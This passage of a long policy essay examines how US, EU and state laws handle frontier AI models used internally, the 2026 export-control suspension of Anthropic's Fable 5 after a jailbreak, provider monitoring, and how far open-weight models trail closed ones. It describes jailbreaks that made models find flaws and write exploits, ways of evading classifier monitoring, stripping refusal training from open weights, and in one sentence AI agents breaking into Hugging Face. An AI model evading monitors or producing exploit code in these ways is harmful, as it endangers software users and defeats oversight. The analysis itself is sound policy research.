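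An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, used a wider definition, in which deploying a frontier model meant using it or making it available to others. Under that definition, Heron would have counted as deployed from April. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original legislation in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The legislature then repealed the original article and replaced it with the version now in the state's code, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

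New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. California doesn't require this filing. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California, though both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act doesn't protect employees who report risks. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

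U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Any company that develops such a model "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The bill would also prohibit a company from deploying a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as releasing a model outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition could not apply to Heron.

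| Law or bill | What counts as deployment | Duties for internal use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing on the market, or putting a system into service, including for own use | Disputed; if the Act applies, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Serious incidents without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Making the model available to a third party | Published framework; review before "extensive" use | Risk summary every quarter; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
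| New York RAISE Act | Making the model available to a third party | As in California, plus registration | Risk summary every quarter; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Federal bill | Releasing the model outside the developer's custody | Cooperation with government testing | Code, data and weights on request |

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

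### Heron's first six months at work

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws and in the federal bill: unclear scope, assessments that become outdated as the model changes, and missing information. Heron's developer would encounter all three gaps between April and September.

Suppose a dozen engineers at an AI company try its model, Heron, on small coding tasks in April. By May, 400 people use it every day, and in June thousands of copies are working on its successor, Heron 2. California and New York require a review when the company decides to use the model "extensively", but neither law defines the word. It might refer to the number of users, the hours of work, or how far the company depends on the results. A cautious lawyer would advise a review in April, but another could argue even in June that the company was still testing Heron, because every task also showed the engineers how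 well it worked.

New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it probably covers Heron, because the company has an office there. The EU's Act applies from April if a court accepts Pistillo's argument and access from Dublin continues. The federal bill would arguably require the company to cooperate from the start, if the company's own research counts as use in interstate commerce.

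Meanwhile Heron keeps changing. In May the company trains it further on private company code. In June the company lets Heron start training runs without asking, and in July it creates three specialised variants. The company has no release date that would force it to stop and test a final version.

The quarterly summaries in California and New York would cover some of this, but perhaps too late. At the pace Anthropic kept in 2026, a model could help build its successor before the next summary was due. Between summaries, each company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, using criteria it writes into its own framework. If the company judges each of Heron's changes to be minor, it never has to disclose their combined effect.

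The federal bill expects the main test to come before release, but Heron is never released. The EU handles this better, at least on paper. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, links new assessments to events instead of dates. It gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that may require an updated report, and Heron's new power to start training runs fits that description. However, the company itself judges whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

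By September, Heron 2 is finished, and the regulators know little about how it was built. New York has the company on its register, but the register doesn't list internal models. California and New York have received summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check what the company wrote. An employee might report a problem, and would have more legal protection in San Francisco than in New York. The federal Department of Energy could demand Heron's weights, but only if it knew that Heron existed.

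Kwon and Casper worry that a regulator can't demand information about a model it doesn't know about. This seems overstated for the biggest companies, because only a handful of American companies build frontier models, and any official could name them and write to each one. A small, secretive company with an unusually efficient training method would be much harder to find.

They also conclude that European regulators would see only a general description of the company's safety policies, because the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. But in their view of the scope, which relies on Pistillo's memorandum, most internal models count as placed on the market once engineers build them into a system. If so, the company should have to submit a detailed report on Heron too. The report would be useful because the code requires it to describe a model's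 use in developing other models. A company that wanted to avoid the report would have another reason to challenge Pistillo's reading of Recital 97.

Some laws now provide for closer checks. The European Union's 2026 amendment sets out how the Commission's AI Office may request information, inspect premises and fine companies when it supervises systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. This supervision also covers deployers "within the same undertaking", which suggests that lawmakers expected companies to use their own systems. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the developer's records could compare its published promises with what its staff did. But an annual audit, like any check on a fixed date, can come too late. An auditor would have arrived months after Heron finished Heron 2, although a company that expects an audit might keep better records.

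### Academics who publish their models

A research exemption can also protect too little. Suppose a university team in Leuven trains a language model to study how such models learn grammar, then publishes the weights so that others can check the results. The team may lose its exemption while Heron's developer keeps its own, even though the team has far less power and is much more open about its work.

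The EU's exemptions protect a research team while its model stays in the laboratory, but publication makes that protection less certain. The temporary exemption ends when someone places the model on the market, even free of charge. The permanent exemption requires science to be the "sole purpose". Pistillo quotes Hacker and colleagues (2023), who argue that a public release probably fails this test. Many computer science projects have both scientific and practical uses, and Pistillo also quotes Van Eecke and Regenhardt (2024), who doubt that the exemption applies to such projects.

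The team could answer that it has not engaged in any commercial activity. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, whether a non-profit body's activity is commercial depends on the individual case, including how regularly the body supplies a product and what it intends. A single publication would probably not count as commercial, but a laboratory that publishes a new model every year with money from industry could be less sure.

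Recital 109 looks more helpful, since it would excuse people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research, though Pistillo thinks it cannot override Article 2(6). His narrow reading of the exemption makes it hard for a frontier company to describe Heron's work as science, but it also takes a defence away from the team in Leuven.

The burden is smaller in practice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model trained with less than 10²³ operations usually doesn't count as general-purpose, and many academic models fall below that. If the team's model is larger, releasing it under a free and open licence removes most of the technical documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. The team would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Researchers who adapt someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they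 use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

These duties would not stop most academic work. But a large company can pay lawyers to find out whether an exemption applies, while a doctoral student may decide not to publish. Legislators could fix this with a clause that expressly protects non-commercial publication below a certain size.

### Bad drafting or a blurred line?

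Other uncertainties also come from drafting. The EU could state in Article 2 that putting a general-purpose model into service triggers the Act, but it did not do so when it amended that article in 2026. New York dropped a definition of "deploy" that included internal use. California has not defined "extensively," though it could do so at any time.

Kwon and Casper suggest doing it by setting a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model. Heron might exceed such a limit in May, whatever the company called its work. The limit would be easy to apply but crude. An internal chatbot that answers questions about holiday leave could exceed it, while a small team that used Heron only for the most important decisions about Heron 2 might stay under it.

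No definition can settle the harder case, in which an engineer accepts training code that Heron wrote, because the company is then using Heron and doing research on Heron 2 at once. If the law treats this as research, the exemption covers one of the most consequential uses of the model, but calling it deployment would mean regulating research.

A law can avoid the choice by regulating a model according to what it does. Kwon and Casper propose triggers such as whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards than a public version. Heron would meet all of these by June. The Leuven team's model would probably meet none while it stayed in the laboratory. Such a rule is clear enough to obey, but lawmakers would have to give up the promise to leave all research unregulated, because the rule would cover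 the laboratories where AI does much of the research.

It also depends on facts that only the company knows. A regulator could use its power over releases, which it can see, to gain some influence over internal use, which it can't. One penalty Kwon and Casper list is restricting a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies with the law. That would be a serious threat to Heron's developer if its income came from older models, but it would have no effect on a company that had no plans to sell anything.

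## Restricting access to hosted models

Regulators can restrict access to a model much more easily when a company hosts it and sells access, because the weights stay on the provider's computers and the provider can cut off any customer at any time. In June 2026 the American government relied on that power to stop foreigners from using two of the most capable models in the world. The provider, Anthropic, had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off all users.

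### What a provider can check

When a customer signs up to use Heron, the developer typically asks for a name, an email address and a means of payment. It then records where each request comes from, what the user asks and how much computing the answer takes, though any of this information can be misleading.

| Question | What the provider has | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | A name and email address, sometimes company documents | The account holder may be a front for someone else |
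| Who pays? | Card or bank details | A reseller may pay for thousands of users |
| Where is the user? | An internet address, which gives a rough location | Cheap software can make a user seem to be in another country |
| What does the user want? | Requests and answers, for as long as the provider keeps them | A user can lie about the purpose or split a harmful job into harmless pieces |
| How much do they use? | An exact count for each account | One person may hold many accounts |

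A provider can refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model, or close the account. Software makes most of these decisions because a popular model receives too many requests for staff to read them all.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how this works for one family of models. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, and smaller AI systems called classifiers check each answer as the model writes it. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, it can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation and decides whether to release it. OpenAI may also review the account's other conversations. This review helps against a thief who asks for an attack in small pieces, since the pieces look more suspicious together. It helps less if the thief spreads them over several accounts or several companies' models.

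Classifiers also block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then gains little, but a programmer fixing an ordinary bug may get a refusal.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can study attempts to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this policy hurts the company's standing with customers. OpenAI is working with business customers on alternatives, including safety controls that the customers run themselves. Such controls might protect a bank's secrets, but OpenAI would then have to trust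 the bank to deal with misuse by its own employees.

Nationality is especially hard to check. American export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the provider would need to know each user's immigration status. A French exchange student in Ohio may have an American bank card and internet address, while an American on holiday in Paris may have a French internet address. The provider could ask every user for a passport, but its customer is often a company, and the users are that company's staff or clients. Under one of Anthropic's partnerships, for example, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) is to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products on it for banks and public bodies. Anthropic would largely depend on TCS to identify all these users.

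A provider often cannot tell what a request is ultimately for. It can confirm that a customer is a security firm with permission to test a bank's software, but it cannot see what an employee does with a working attack after copying it to another computer.

### The June 12 letter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. This is close to deVadoss's proposal for hazardous functions, in which verified operators get abilities that the public does not.

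Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the finding.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main demand, which was that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

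The requirement took effect at once. Because Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, it disabled both models for every customer within hours. Americans therefore lost access to Fable 5 even though the restriction did not apply to them. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, defending the government, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. When the company later checked the one demonstration attack, every model it tried could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

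Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for other researchers to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting its position. The government gave much less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation handles such evaluations. According to Anthropic, the same centre tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

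On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees without a licence, though Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

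This was an impressive demonstration of control, but an imprecise one. One letter on a Friday evening stopped public use of a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which nobody could have done if those people had held copies of the weights. But a provider can reliably exclude foreigners only by checking everyone's citizenship, including that of the Americans it wants to keep as users. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, presumably to comply with the order.

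The shutdown also worried foreign governments. National Law Review reports that at a summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about the danger of an American off switch. He said it would hurt American AI companies and the economies building on their products. A foreign hospital or bank that fears another shutdown has a reason to choose a model it can download.

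### Is a model's answer an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

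Notices of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, are common in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often uses them to require licences for sales to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter was broader than any before it. It extended a rule about military spies in a few named countries to ordinary civilians in other countries, such as Canada.

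Treating access to a model as an export was also new. Exporting usually means sending something abroad, such as a machine, a blueprint or a copy of a program. American law also covers "deemed exports", so an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague may be treated as having exported it to China. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program.

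Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user probably receives no such thing. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, source code or design. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown points to three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The opinions are still on the department's website, and companies have widely relied on them.

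In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the Commerce Department lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, though legislatures sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

The department could reply that access gives the technology away a little at a time, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can recover something like a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. If the chance of slow, difficult copying doesn't make a program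 a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one. The comparison would weaken if distilling a model proved much easier than reverse-engineering a program, but the department would still have to explain why the first ordinary question counts as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might themselves count as technology. Under this theory the department could restrict dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers to foreigners, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute. The letter also named the two models but did not mention any type of answer.

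A rule on weights would fit export law more easily, and the Biden administration made one, requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. According to National Law Review, the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would stop enforcing this rule but never formally removed it. Reviving the rule would not have cut off ordinary users, because they never receive the weights.

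Four members of Congress, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether he had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review was required, because "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the process used for licences. That may be a good answer for the military-intelligence regulation, but it is less clearly one for the section on emerging technologies.

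Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but did not settle whether the controls had been lawful.

### The effect on Anthropic's own researchers

The June 12 letter applied to foreigners who worked at Anthropic, including those in its American offices, so its rule on access to a finished model also restricted their research. An employee could have helped train Mythos 5 in May and then needed a government licence to use it in June.

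This part of the letter probably had the best legal basis. Some employees work directly with the weights, and giving a foreign employee the weights probably does count as a release of technology. The department therefore had stronger authority over the people inside the laboratory than over the customers outside it, which is the reverse of what supporters of use-based regulation want.

Restricting staff could also have made the safety problem worse. Rozenshtein points out that it might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. He thinks that in the long term it would make it hard for American companies to hire the foreign specialists they depend on.

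Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. For the next four days, as the two letters were worded, a Canadian engineer at the company still needed a licence to use the version with more safeguards.

The drafters could have avoided all this by exempting employees from the start. The case shows that officials writing in a hurry may produce an access rule that interferes with research, not that every such rule must. But a staff exemption has drawbacks. If the fear is that foreign intelligence services will obtain a model, an employee with access to the weights is a greater risk than a customer with a chat window. Exempting all staff also does nothing about the internal use that worries Kwon and Casper.

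### Trusted partners first

A provider can avoid much of the difficulty of checking customers by first releasing a model to very few of them, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. The purpose is to give defenders a head start. If a company that makes hospital software gets the model a month before criminals have anything as good, it can repair flaws that they would otherwise exploit.

The provider can check a few dozen partners thoroughly and ask each to name the people who will use the model. But somebody has to decide whom to trust, and everyone else has to wait, including small utilities and hospitals that may have the weakest defences. A short head start may also achieve little, because a repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it.

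The American government took a part in that decision on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, officials use classified tests of hacking ability to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it and count as "covered frontier models". The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

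The 30 days come before the partners get the model, although people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. The order does not limit how long the model may then stay with the partners. The same section says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

Before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25. It was the first time the US government had made such a request before an American company's launch. OpenAI released the model to a small group the next day. Quartz (2026) reports that the group had 20 partners and quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

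OpenAI complied with the request but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The delay lasted only twelve days, and OpenAI's staff could keep using the model throughout, so the restriction can hardly have slowed the company's research. Such a short delay can't have given defenders much of a head start either.

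The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people whom officials had briefed, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks but not open models, and that it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access.

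With that last condition, the review would restrict internal use as well as release. It resembles a short version of the wait Amodei proposed in November, but it would come later in a model's life. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for the public. If Heron's developer followed that advice, it would submit the model in May, after its engineers had worked with it for a month.

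### Voluntary review or licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

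*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, argues that the administration decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. No single step amounts to licensing, but any company thinking of declining the voluntary review now knows what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks after Anthropic received the June 12 letter.

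Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any law behind the system. He warns that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or treat one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. He presents these as possibilities, without evidence that either has happened. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

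The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's technology policy than its opponents are, also made this charge. By June 26, its post *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an "involuntary licensing" regime in practice.

Officials maintain that the review is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own limited launch that way. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His reply supports Conner's reading more than it rebuts it. A Semafor columnist suggests a kinder explanation for the secrecy, that the government has barely worked out a method and has little to hide.

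Companies would be better off with real licensing in one respect, because a company with a licence knows that it may go ahead. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and received its approval. But the government restricted the model three days after the launch.

Developers can't currently tell whether the government's review applies to their models. Published criteria would help, although a precise threshold might let a developer stay just below it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that export rules have long stated how strong an encryption product must be before it needs review, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. Officials could likewise state publicly what kind of hacking ability triggers a review of an AI model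 and keep the tests secret.

"Licensing" seems a fair word for what the few companies at the frontier face. But the arrangement is fragile because it depends on a legal claim that access is an export. If a court rejected that claim, companies could decline the review with much less to fear from the Commerce Department. The government would still have other kinds of pressure. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, observes that it could impose the same conditions through its contracts.

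### Catching misuse

Providers also restrict access without a government order, by finding and banning people who misuse their models. OpenAI has published reports on such bans since 2024.

In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. In August it banned accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and social media comments, some of them about the American presidential election.

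These bans are good evidence that a provider can sometimes link ordinary-looking accounts to a hostile government. An identity check alone might not reveal that link, because a campaign can hire people with genuine passports to hold its accounts.

OpenAI reports the campaigns it catches, but nobody knows how many it misses. A ban also doesn't necessarily end a campaign, because the operators can write their own material or switch to another company's model.

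Influence campaigns may also be easier to catch than other kinds of misuse, because they have to publish something. An investigator can compare a suspicious article with the text in an account's logs, whereas a burglar who uses a model to plan a break-in leaves no published text to compare. Providers' success in catching propaganda is therefore weak evidence that they would notice preparations for a cyberattack.

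Deliberate tests can show how well a hosted model's filters resist the attacks that testers think of. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to find jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. Such tests can't show how many paying customers have a harmful purpose, or what those customers do after OpenAI closes their accounts. Some will open new accounts under other names, and others can download an open-weight model, which doesn't require an account.

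## Models that can be copied: open weights, distillation and theft

Closing a customer's account does little if the customer can get the same abilities elsewhere. Another developer may have published the weights of a similar model. A rival can train its own model on the restricted model's answers, and a thief can copy the weights. Downloading published weights matters most at present because it is legal, free and open to everyone.

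### What a developer gives up by publishing

Suppose Heron's weights go online in December and someone in Lisbon copies them to her own machines. She has no account for the developer to close, and her requests never leave her computers, so the developer has no log of them. If researchers discover in January that Heron is good at designing poisons, the developer can remove the files from its website, but it can't delete her copy or the ones she has passed on.

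She also escapes most of the safeguards. The classifiers that check requests to a hosted model run on the provider's computers and don't come with the download. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who holds the weights can often reverse that training easily.

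The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Beijing company Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 without the company's involvement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks.

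A developer can still act before it publishes a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The extra work seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

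The loss of control benefits users because nobody can read their data or withdraw the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A technology executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* says that Hugging Face chose open models because it could not get access to closed ones that were capable enough.

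### How far behind the open models are

Most estimates put open models two to eight months behind hosted ones, and much of the variation between estimates comes from the choice of test. If the gap were years, open models would hardly affect rules on hosted ones.

CAISI scores models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The chance of a right answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then compares the model with earlier American models of similar ability.

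In April 2026 CAISI applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, its model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 91%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because private tests are harder to prepare for and CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. It adds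 that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts that may run open models badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running the model itself.

Hacking tests give somewhat different results. Using 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks, AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier.

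The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The assessment does not express this gap in months. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but the simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not mean it could break into a well-defended company.

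*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) has the newest figures. It measures the time between the release of an open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index.

| Open-weight model | Measured by | Kind of test | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General, partly private | About 8 months |
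| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General, partly private | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | General index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General index | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | General index | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on December 3, but was by then 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, was the best American open model.

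All these figures start from the day a closed model became available to customers. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between a developer's best internal model and the best downloadable model is therefore probably longer than these figures.

The gap may also grow. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that tighter limits on rented chips and better defences against copying could put Chinese models nine months behind. This forecast rests partly on unconfirmed reports that Z.ai has postponed releases.

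### What a delay buys

Suppose Heron's developer offers the model's hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, starting in June. Attackers get similar abilities when the developer lifts the restriction or when an equally good open model appears, whichever happens first. If the restriction would last D months and open models trail by L months, the defenders' head start is the smaller of D and L.

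For example, if an open model matches Heron after seven months, a two-year restriction on Heron protects people for only those seven months. For the other 17, it mostly inconveniences honest customers, who can't use Heron while criminals use its free equivalent.

Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find. If finding a flaw in hospital software takes two months, writing and testing a repair takes two more, and the hospital installs the repair three months later, the hospital is exposed to that flaw for seven months. It would have a month to spare if open models trailed by eight months, but would be at risk for a month if they trailed by six. With a gap of 64 days, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, attackers would be able to find the flaw before the software maker had finished the repair.

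In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to everyone.

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a paper on 13 large American firms with early access to an AI model. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get the model, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. They disclosed about 40% more than 26 large firms outside China. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since those 26 firms are more similar to the 13. However, Anthropic chose the participants, and the paper counts how many flaws were disclosed, not how many were repaired.

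A repair can help attackers, because developers sometimes publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, as Firefox's do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. A head start in finding flaws is much less useful if the software maker takes weeks to deliver the repair.

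Companies disclosed so many critical software flaws in October 2026 that commentators called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders may mean the system is working, because more people are patching software. Defenders as well as attackers can cause a surge in disclosures, so the surge alone does not show that open models did the damage.

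The evidence supports the claim that delay helps defenders. The benefit goes first to the chosen partners and then to users who install updates quickly, while a small clinic with old software may get nothing. Delay helps less when there is no patch. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, six months would rarely be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

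### Who uses open models, and on whose computers

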